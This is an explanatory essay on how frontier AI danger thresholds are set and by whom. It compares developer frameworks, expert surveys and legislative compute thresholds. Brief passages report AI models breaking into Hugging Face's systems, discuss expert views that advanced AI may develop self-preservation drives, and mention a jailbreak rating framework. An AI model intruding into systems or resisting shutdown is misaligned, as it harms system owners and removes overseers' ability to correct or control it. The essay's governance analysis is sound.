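# Public participation in setting capability and risk thresholds for frontier AI

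## How AI danger thresholds are set today, and by whom

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Since 2023 these companies have published frontier safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists twelve developers with such a policy, including Microsoft, Amazon and the Korean internet company Naver. The frameworks began as voluntary documents, but *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

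Each framework contains thresholds beyond which the developer considers a model too dangerous to release, or even to keep training, without stronger protection. Company staff write these thresholds with advice from experts they select. Some people would leave the task with companies. Others would give it to legislatures or to citizens chosen by lot, or would split it so that the public decides how much risk is acceptable and experts work out what that means for a particular model.

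### Four kinds of threshold

A capability threshold describes a level of model ability that calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry once it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known biological or chemical threats than the tools available in 2021 did.

A risk threshold states a limit as a probability and a severity of harm. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates industrial safety, treats a yearly chance of death of 1 in 10,000 as the most that an industrial activity may impose on a member of the public. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, specifies a severity but no probability. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths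 or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework starts much higher, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

A compute threshold is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. A red line marks a capability or behaviour as unacceptable whatever the safeguards. Chinese and Western scientists set one in a joint statement in Beijing in March 2024, declaring that AI systems must not copy or improve themselves unless people have expressly approved this and are helping with it.

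Company frameworks rest mainly on capability thresholds because a developer can test what a model does, whereas nobody has the accident statistics needed to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Setting these thresholds still requires a judgement about acceptable risk. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, Google DeepMind works out the main ways a model could cause severe harm, identifies the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to do so, and calls that set a Critical Capability Level. It then deems any model that reaches neither this level nor a lower "tracked" one to pose an acceptable risk. Moving the level up or down therefore changes how much risk other people bear, even though the level is worded only in terms of what the model can do.

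Public participation means any process by which people who are neither officials nor appointed experts influence a decision, including open consultations and referendums. Deliberation is a more demanding form in which participants hear evidence and give reasons before they judge, unlike respondents to an ordinary opinion poll. Sortition is the choice of participants by lot, as for a jury, usually with adjustments so that the group mirrors the population. A citizens' assembly is a body chosen by sortition that deliberates and then makes recommendations or decisions. A small one is often called a citizens' panel.

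### One threshold taken apart

The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026) includes a threshold for automated research and development. Anthropic worries that AI systems that do the work of large research teams could advance weapons, energy technology or AI itself fast enough to threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. For now, it tests only for the automation of AI research. It considers this domain easier to assess than others and thinks a sudden advance in it could quickly lead to the other dangers the policy covers.

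Anthropic will treat the threshold as crossed if it determines that its models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It will do the same if there is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires four conditions. The company must observe or expect overall AI capabilities to progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to the research. The pace must also be twice the fastest it has observed without such contributions over at least three model generations. It must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

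Doubling the rate of progress here means fitting two years of growth into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". At double the rate, the scaleup in a year would be 9 × 9, or 81. Making every researcher twice as productive would not necessarily achieve this, because twice the input may not produce twice the progress.

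A laboratory can measure some of this. It can give a model and an engineer the same task, calculate the cost of the computing power the model used, and compare successive models on a set of tests. Other parts have to be estimated, such as how fast research would have gone without AI help. The rest are choices that no experiment can settle, including the factor of five, the factor of two and the three-generation baseline. Requiring models to replace all the researchers is also a choice, since replacing nine-tenths of them would also change the world a good deal. Anthropic grants that earlier, more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements might be sensible. Anthropic also makes the decisive judgement, because it decides what counts as "plausible" and "substantially" when it applies the threshold.

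For the same danger, self-improvement, OpenAI sets its Critical threshold at either a superhuman research-scientist agent or a full generation of model improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Both companies' definitions are defensible, but they differ enough that a model could cross one threshold and not the other.

The July revision of Anthropic's threshold depended on a choice of this kind. The company had to decide whether the threshold would be crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace stayed constant or slowed. Suppose yearly progress would have dropped from ninefold to threefold without AI, and AI tools keep it at ninefold. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been, since a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains, but no faster than the fastest past rate. Anthropic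 decided that such a case does not cross the threshold, because the trend might well continue as it is, and the company wants to catch the onset of "dramatic recursive self-improvement". Someone equally well informed might worry more about research coming to depend on AI, and set the threshold to include such a case.

Tests are also becoming less decisive on questions they used to settle, so more depends on who judges the results. Anthropic (2026) recorded in its public policy log on February 10 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the automated-research threshold then in force. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In the July revision log, it acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

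### The chain of approval at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it. The board of directors approves the changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and appoint part of its board. The trustees can give their views on a new threshold but can't veto it.

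Anthropic applies its thresholds through a separate process. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on its models. Its specialists draft the report, colleagues look for weaknesses, and the company usually also asks trusted outside experts for feedback. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make what the policy calls "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment goes ahead. The board and the Trust learn of the decision afterwards.

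A system's absolute risk is the whole risk it poses, and its marginal risk is what it adds to the risk that other systems already pose. A developer can argue that its model is dangerous in absolute terms but adds little risk because competitors' models are just as dangerous. Anthropic's board and the Trust must both approve the report beforehand only if that argument plays a major role in the decision to proceed. This rule has mattered more since February 2026, when Anthropic recast its strictest requirements as recommendations for the whole industry that it does not promise to follow alone.

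Anthropic's reports undergo external review under narrow conditions. Anthropic must complete a full review when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and is too heavily redacted for public readers to judge its conclusions. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review in other cases, and it approves the choice of reviewers. Reviewers must have significant expertise in testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities and propensities, incentives to be candid, and no financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there.

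Those are good criteria for choosing people to check a technical argument, but they exclude nearly everyone else. Anthropic asks the reviewers whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning holds, where they disagree and how to reduce the risks further. It does not ask them where the threshold should be, though they may publish almost any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information, including that a threshold is too lax.

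Anthropic itself writes in the policy that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers, deciding who must make a case for safety and which cases are adequate.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

At OpenAI, the chief executive has more power over the thresholds. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders approves the threat models on which the thresholds are based and reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework, but it only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and chair. A board committee provides oversight, and the board may reverse a decision.

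Outsiders comment at OpenAI's invitation. The company takes feedback "where appropriate" from academics, independent specialists, industry bodies and the US government, and the advisory group may ask for an independent expert opinion. More officers can propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, including the general counsel and the heads of security and compliance. The legal department runs that process and presents material changes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary.

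OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. On August 7, 2026, it determined that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the designation on September 1. The 2025 framework calls for a halt to further development at that point until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold, and let Astra workloads continue if they met its new security rules. The framework assigns no one else to judge whether this amounted to the promised halt, so that decision was OpenAI's.

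OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI said it intended to involve external organisations as its approach developed, but it did not name any or promise them a part in setting thresholds. As of September 28, it was still working on a framework for the evidence that should precede further large training runs, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Outsiders cannot easily tell even which employees do this work. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI maintains that the team still exists (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

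Google DeepMind defines its own capability levels and brings in external parties "where required or appropriate". In an update on its AI responsibility work, Google (2026) says that an internal forum, Launch Review, approves model releases, and describes a further council of Google's senior managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its Frontier Safety Framework that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 version, is positive about the update overall but describes its new governance section as thin, and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent external safety testing, but the outside testers assess models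 against the thresholds and do not set them.

### What governments have asked for

Governments have also sought a say in setting thresholds. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, initially signed by sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Under the commitments, they should define these thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate", and explain how they chose them.

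A separate clause, on transparency, mentions the public. In it, the companies agreed to explain "how, if at all", outsiders such as governments, civil society, academics and the public are involved in assessing risks, judging whether a framework is adequate and checking that the company follows it. A company can therefore meet this commitment by stating that it does not involve the public. OpenAI (2025), reporting on its voluntary commitments for the February 2025 Paris summit, said the coming revision of its framework and risk thresholds drew on real-world testing, expert feedback and emerging research.

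Britain and the United States also have institutes that could supply the government input. The UK's AI Security Institute was founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. Both test frontier models, in some cases before release and by agreement with the developer, and both publish research and guidance. Neither has the power to set a threshold or block a release. If an institute finds that a model can help with a cyberattack, the developer's own framework determines the response. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published after the company's models had broken into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, calls for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment.

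### Where the public enters, and where it does not

The public can read the rules and some of the results. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish their frameworks, and Anthropic also discloses where it has redacted a Risk Report and tries to give a brief reason. At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the full report, while the public version may omit trade secrets and anything that could help someone cause harm.

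The public learns of policy changes late. Anthropic releases a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, and OpenAI allows itself 30 days after a material update to its Frontier Governance Framework to publish the changes and its reasons. Neither company's rules provide for public comment on a draft. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, which left little time to object to a threshold before the next version appeared.

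Informal comments can still change a policy's wording. After version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy appeared in February 2026, readers noticed that the automated-research threshold could mean either doubled progress in AI capabilities or doubled productivity among researchers. Anthropic specified progress in capabilities in version 3.1, a little over five weeks later. This is participation in the broad sense, but a limited form of it. The readers were probably specialists, since the point was a fine one. Their comments led Anthropic to clarify the threshold but not to change its level, and no rule required the company to respond.

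OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework offers the public the broadest formal opportunity to take part. Under it, the company may seek input from experts "and other stakeholders", who could include lay people, but only to help assess risks and safeguards, and OpenAI need not seek it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closest to a body that represents people outside a company, but its trustees choose their own successors. Lay people have no vote on thresholds at Anthropic or OpenAI, and no right to reasons when the company rejects an objection. Citizens can otherwise take part only through the governments they elect, which may advise on thresholds under the Seoul commitments if a company considers it appropriate.

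## The case for leaving thresholds to developers and experts

Some people think it is fine for lay citizens to have no vote on thresholds. A threshold is based on a threat model, an account of how someone could use an AI model to cause harm, and on test results that few people can assess. To judge how much help with a biological weapon is too much, a person has to know at which steps in making one novices usually fail, whether a test covers those steps, and how much better the model would do with more time or better tools. Most voters know none of this and have little reason to learn it, so if they voted, they would either repeat what specialists had told them or guess.

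### Why lay judgement of risk goes wrong

Lawyers and psychologists had this argument over pollution and other health hazards long before frontier AI. In *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, based on lectures he gave before joining the US Supreme Court, Stephen Breyer (1995) examined what goes wrong when American agencies try to reduce health risks. A review of the book in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, also titled *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, gives an example. The public worries a lot about industrial pollution of waterways, which is visible and well publicized, and hardly at all about radon, a radioactive gas that collects unseen in houses. Experts at the Environmental Protection Agency consider radon the greater risk. Breyer proposed a new independent agency with enough prestige and authority to build one coherent system for many kinds of risk.

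The legal scholar Cass Sunstein went further in *The Laws of Fear* (2002), concluding that people make many mistakes about risk and that sensible law will "follow statistical evidence, not ordinary people". His *Fear and Liberty* (2004) explains two of these mistakes. When people use the availability heuristic, they judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, so a memorable incident can make a risk seem far larger than it is. When they show probability neglect, they fix on the worst case and stop asking how likely it is. For instance, people said they would pay about the same to remove a vividly described cancer risk from arsenic in water whether the risk was small or ten times larger.

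Both mistakes could distort a threshold for AI. Sunstein worried mainly about exaggerated fear, but the availability heuristic can also make people complacent. No AI system has helped to start a pandemic, so people who judge that risk by memory might set the limit too loosely. The argument for experts therefore requires only that lay people judge rare disasters badly, whether they overestimate or underestimate the danger.

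Sunstein's 2005 book *Laws of Fear* recommended giving authority to experts insulated from politics. In *Fear of Democracy* (2005), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues objected that this misreads lay people, whose perceptions of risk also reflect their cultural outlook, so an official who corrects a fear as a miscalculation may be overriding a value. *Risk regulation* (2006), a short note on the exchange, found their critique stronger than their rather vague ideas for new institutions.

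The federal judge Stephen Williams (1995), in *Risk Regulations and Its Hazards*, admired Breyer's account of inconsistent regulation but thought it almost completely neglected interest groups. He quoted an observer's joke that Breyer would hand most problems to "a room full of people as smart as he is", but those people would still face pressure from anyone with money at stake.

Breyer and Sunstein wanted to insulate experts from political pressure, and the agency Breyer proposed would have had no products to sell. The staff who write an AI developer's thresholds work for a company that earns money by releasing models. The argument that lay people misjudge risks therefore supports an independent body of specialists better than it supports a developer, and extending it to developers requires further premises.

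### The argument applied to AI

Few writers on AI openly make the full case for leaving thresholds to developers and experts. Tech Policy Press's *The participatory turn*, which favours more participation, says loud arguments against democratising AI are rare. Parts of the case appear in writing about company frameworks, private governance and the drawbacks of participation.

The industry's version of the argument begins with the kind of harm. The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit whose member companies in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) argues that countries generally recognise the extreme risks that frontier AI frameworks cover, such as chemical and biological weapons, whereas culture may shape how people see other AI harms. The Forum therefore considers extreme risks especially well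 suited to the methods of safety engineering. This would answer part of Kahan and Slovic's objection, because people who disagree about offensive speech can agree that an engineered pandemic would be terrible, and specialists can then work out which models make one more likely.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a reason to rely on developers. So few companies build frontier systems that government can keep track of them without a large and rapid expansion. Those companies also lead the industry, so their practices tend to become the benchmark for everyone else. The case for relying on developers also assumes that they know their own models best, because they run the tests and see the failures, and that they can change a threshold within weeks when a test stops working.

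The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues in *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022) that broad participation in AI governance answers no real demand of legitimacy, overlaps with existing institutions, and uses so many resources that it leads to injustices of its own. His point about resources is strong for thresholds, since a body of citizens that had to learn the subject afresh for each of Anthropic's revisions in 2026 would have done little else. His point about overlap gives developers less support. Existing institutions make extra participation redundant only if they make the decision, and at present no elected body sets the thresholds in company frameworks.

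Some of the evidence against lay input also reflects how organisers ran public-input exercises. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* quotes participants in one exercise who had not grasped its purpose or the basic limitations of language models, and blames the organisers for failing to brief them. Members of a citizens' panel, who hear evidence first, may judge differently.

### How experts would answer for their decisions

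Defenders of expert authority expect publication, independent review, reputation and liability to hold experts accountable, as voting does for elected officials.

Publication lets rival specialists find mistakes, as readers of Anthropic's policy did when they noticed an ambiguous threshold. This check works only while companies and governments keep publishing. In August 2026 the White House and leading AI companies agreed on a voluntary arrangement for the government to review frontier models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to release the agreement, so the public and much of the industry could not learn which models it covers or what its thresholds are. There may be security reasons for the secrecy, but it prevents outside experts from criticising the thresholds.

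Independent review has made more progress. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which relies on internal controls and independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the result continued self-regulation. Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a positive step in many ways, though one that left other questions open. The companies have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Auditors can catch a company that breaks its own rules, but they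 normally test conduct against a standard someone else has written, so an audit may leave a lax threshold in place.

Developers have reason to choose their thresholds carefully even if no official sets them. A company's reputation suffers if customers, staff or investors think it reckless, and a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes also has a financial motive to be careful. Both checks weaken as the harm grows, because a catastrophe could cost more than the company is worth and the damage to its reputation would come too late to protect anyone.

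Statutory penalties are another possibility. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025*, New York's RAISE Act requires developers to describe in detail how they handle each element of their frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of $1 million or more for violations. A company could meet both requirements with a very permissive threshold, provided it described the threshold accurately. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 272 experts' judgements, notes that aviation, medicine and nuclear power combine liability with mandatory standards and enforcement, and calls comparable mechanisms for AI "nascent or absent".

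### What the experts themselves want

The case for deferring to experts on thresholds should take account of whom those experts would put in charge. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked specialists in autumn 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The team came from GovAI, the University of Oxford and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Of the 379 people they invited, 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 were AI researchers from outside it. In total, 166 people took part.

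| Who should set thresholds? | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

Leaving thresholds to companies alone scored lowest of all 98 statements. Respondents were almost as opposed to letting companies set them for the time being, which is roughly what happens now. Two concerns help explain this opposition. Respondents agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54), and only the statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds scored higher (1.56). They also feared that companies would play down risks to stay within a limit (1.44).

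Other experts share the distrust. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) cite a survey by Uuk and colleagues in which 51% to 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set such thresholds. Raman and colleagues argue that industry cannot decide alone because tolerance for risk varies between sectors, institutions and countries. A loss of infrastructure that a rich country could absorb might be catastrophic for a poorer one.

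None of this shows support for public control. The panels that respondents favoured would include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people, so experts and organised interests could easily dominate them. When asked who should provide input, respondents gave academic and research institutions a score of 1.43, AI companies 1.12, the people most affected 1.04 and the public 0.66. These experts therefore agreed that the public should provide input, but less strongly than they did for the other three groups. Some warned that lay people often lack the technical knowledge to contribute much.

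They were neutral (−0.02) on basing risk thresholds on the risks people seem to accept in everyday activities such as driving. That statement was about inferring acceptable risk from behaviour, so the score doesn't show what they thought of asking people directly.

Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive. Every question was optional, and fewer than 130 people answered the one about who should set thresholds. Just over a fifth of those who gave their sector worked in the private sector, and their answers sometimes differed from everyone else's. For example, they were much less supportive of requiring companies to notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.5, against 1.33 among the rest). A sample with more company staff might have produced results more favorable to companies, though it would have had to close a large gap.

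The OECD also held a "public consultation" on its AI website from July to October 2024. It advertised it through a blog post, email and LinkedIn, and anyone willing to log in could answer six open questions. Forty-five people took part, including at least three who also answered the expert survey. They recommended 79 resources, including 37 academic papers. The participants evidently already followed the subject, so their answers are almost no evidence of what the wider public thinks.

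### How far the experts disagree

Experts disagree about the size of the danger, which complicates the case for giving them authority over thresholds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers in a large 2023 survey gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very large numbers. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of the survey's 2,778 respondents put the chance of outcomes as bad as extinction at 10% or more.

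*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines why experts' estimates of existential risk from AI range from effectively zero (Yann LeCun) to 99% (Roman Yampolskiy). Field surveyed 111 specialists and found that their beliefs clustered into two outlooks. One group regarded AI as a tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves, while the other expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, including self-preservation. When asked whether people overstate catastrophic risks, safety researchers averaged 1.57 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), while industry staff averaged 3.57.

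Field also found that 63% of respondents knew nothing about "instrumental convergence", or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. The least worried respondents knew the least about such concepts. They may have been less worried because they knew less, or people who already doubt the danger may not read about it. The safety researchers knew somewhat less about ordinary machine learning. The sample is small, with a response rate of about 10% and only around ten safety researchers, but it suggests that the people skilled at building AI are often not the ones who know about its possible dangers.

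Experts also disagree about more concrete matters. In a 2025 survey cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem (one of a set of famous open questions in mathematics) by 2040, and another quarter gave it a 30% chance. According to the same review, changing the wording of a question can substantially change experts' answers.

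Better methods might narrow the range, but they are not ready. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the extreme difficulty of estimating risk as the main argument against relying on risk thresholds, and adds that they may tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to list questions the field still has not answered.

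A question can remain technical even when experts disagree about it. Scientists often disagree until someone makes the right measurement, and a lay panel would not know the probability of catastrophe any better than they do. But someone has to set the threshold before that measurement is made, and the result depends heavily on which experts are chosen. A panel of Field's industry respondents would probably tolerate more risk than a panel of his safety researchers, so technical skill can't settle who should be on the panel.

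Deferring to experts may also mean overruling developers. The specialists in the MIT study judged that, without new safeguards, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a less tangible disaster such as the collapse of democratic norms. According to the study, most established systems of risk regulation would treat such a probability as intolerable. If these experts are right, following their advice would probably require much stricter limits than companies have chosen.

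Even if every expert agreed that the chance of disaster was 5%, they would still have to decide whether that risk was worth taking for new medicines, cheaper goods or an advantage over a rival country. A virologist can say how much a model helps someone make a pathogen, but has no special authority on how much danger other people should accept in return for benefits they may not receive.

### What the industry has conceded

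The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, has accepted this last point. At the end of its June 2025 report on thresholds, the Forum asks what level of risk from frontier AI is acceptable and how to weigh benefits against harms. It answers that developers can be open about their thresholds and reasoning, but that the final decision "requires inclusive public discourse, diverse stakeholder input, and appropriate governance structures". The Forum so treats extreme risks as a subject for safety engineering, but leaves society to decide how much risk is acceptable. It did not say where or when that discussion should take place, or who should organise it.

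No such process appears in the Forum's later records. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), published that December, describes meetings every two months at which biosafety experts from inside and outside the companies discussed threat models, tests, thresholds and safeguards. These meetings informed a May 2025 paper on an emerging industry consensus about a core biosafety threshold. All six board members listed in the report work for member companies. The Forum's *Publications* page, which runs to the summer of 2026, lists later papers on third-party assessment, cyber risks, the security of AI agents and other technical subjects, but none of the titles concerns public input or acceptable risk.

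The Forum did open a public comment period in November 2026. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* invites "external experts and organizations" to comment by December 21 on a method for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. The method scores each jailbreak on the capabilities it unlocks and how easily an attacker could find and use it. Security specialists can improve such a scale without deciding how much risk other people should have to bear.

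## The case for leaving thresholds to legislatures

On one view, the legislature is already the place for the public discussion of acceptable risk that the Frontier Model Forum called for. Voters choose its members and can remove them. It holds hearings, records votes and can bind every developer that does business in its territory, including those that would never sign a voluntary commitment. Its members also routinely weigh concerns as different as safety, jobs, medicines and national security, which specialists in biology or computing are not specially trained to do.

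OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a developer's own proposal for an American federal law, holds that decisions about frontier risks "should be made through representative government, not by private companies acting alone". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* encourages companies to experiment with limits on risk, but calls regulators the most legitimate actors to define them. If legislatures set the thresholds, Himmelreich's objection that extra participation duplicates existing institutions becomes much stronger. So far, most of the thresholds that legislatures have written into law are compute thresholds.

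### Counting operations

Training a model consists of simple arithmetic repeated an enormous number of times. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* compares compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. The numbers that training adjusts are the model's parameters, and the text it learns from arrives as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in about six operations: a multiplication and an addition when the model predicts what comes next, and about four more when the training program works out how to correct the parameter. So, roughly:

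training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters (10¹¹) on 16.7 trillion tokens (1.67 × 10¹³) takes about 10²⁵ operations (6 × 10¹¹ × 1.67 × 10¹³). To reach 10²⁶, its developer could use ten times as much text, or make both the model and the text a little over three times as large (316 billion parameters and 53 trillion tokens). The formula covers only the main training run. California's law also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

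Legislators like to use training compute as a measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts, but can't test for dangerous capabilities until there is a model to test. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends compute for that reason, but only as a first filter to pick out models for closer study. The experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed disagreed about compute thresholds in general but widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable.

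### Europe's 10²⁵

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, in 2021, had no compute threshold. Negotiators for the European Parliament, the member governments and the Commission agreed on 10²⁵ floating-point operations in December 2023, in talks closed to the public. The public dispute beforehand was about whether to impose binding rules on the makers of general-purpose models at all, which France, Germany and Italy had resisted. Elected politicians did vote for the threshold, but only as part of the whole Act, which Parliament and the governments approved in 2024.

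Under the EU AI Act, a developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The developer can contest the presumption of systemic risk with evidence about the model's capabilities (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date when the Commission could begin fining developers who neglect them.

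The Act also directs the European Commission to amend the threshold as technology changes, according to the Commission's *Article 51* page. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which officials write and which takes effect unless Parliament or the member governments object. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the summer of 2026.

### America's 10²⁶

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the higher American threshold, 10²⁶ operations. Developers planning to train a model above it had to report their training plans, security and safety test results to the federal government. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was among those who recommended the threshold, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. Congress never voted on it, and President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. xAI's Grok 3 became the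 first model to exceed the threshold in February 2025, as Maldonado notes in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, so no released model crossed it while the order was in force.

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed safety protocols and a way to shut the model down. Outside auditors would have checked the developer's compliance, and the developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have updated which models the law covered.

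Gizmodo's *California Governor Vetoes AI Bill Aimed at Preventing Catastrophic Harms* describes weeks of competing lobbying over the bill by technology firms, celebrities, billionaires and people who build AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) summarised the case against the bill's thresholds in a review of state bills. Critics objected that regulators could not adopt other metrics as the technology changed. They expected the bill to end up covering routine development while missing smaller models that more efficient training had made dangerous.

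Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, largely on this ground. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether anyone used a system in a high-risk setting. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that rules on use come too late, because once someone has built an unsafe system nobody can enforce such rules on its users, let alone on the system itself. They disagreed about where danger arises. The size of the training run is relevant evidence if the danger lies in what a model can do, but of little use to a regulator if it lies mainly in where people use the model.

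Newsom then asked three academics and policy leaders to convene the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published a draft report for comment in March 2025. The final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advised lawmakers to make sure they could change a threshold's metric as well as its value. Wiener wrote some of the report's recommendations into a narrower bill, SB 53, which became law exactly a year after the veto and took effect on January 1, 2026.

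SB 53 kept SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations but dropped most of the requirements that would have applied above it. Every developer above the threshold must publish a short report on each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it and summarise their risk assessments. The law does not let California block a release, and it caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

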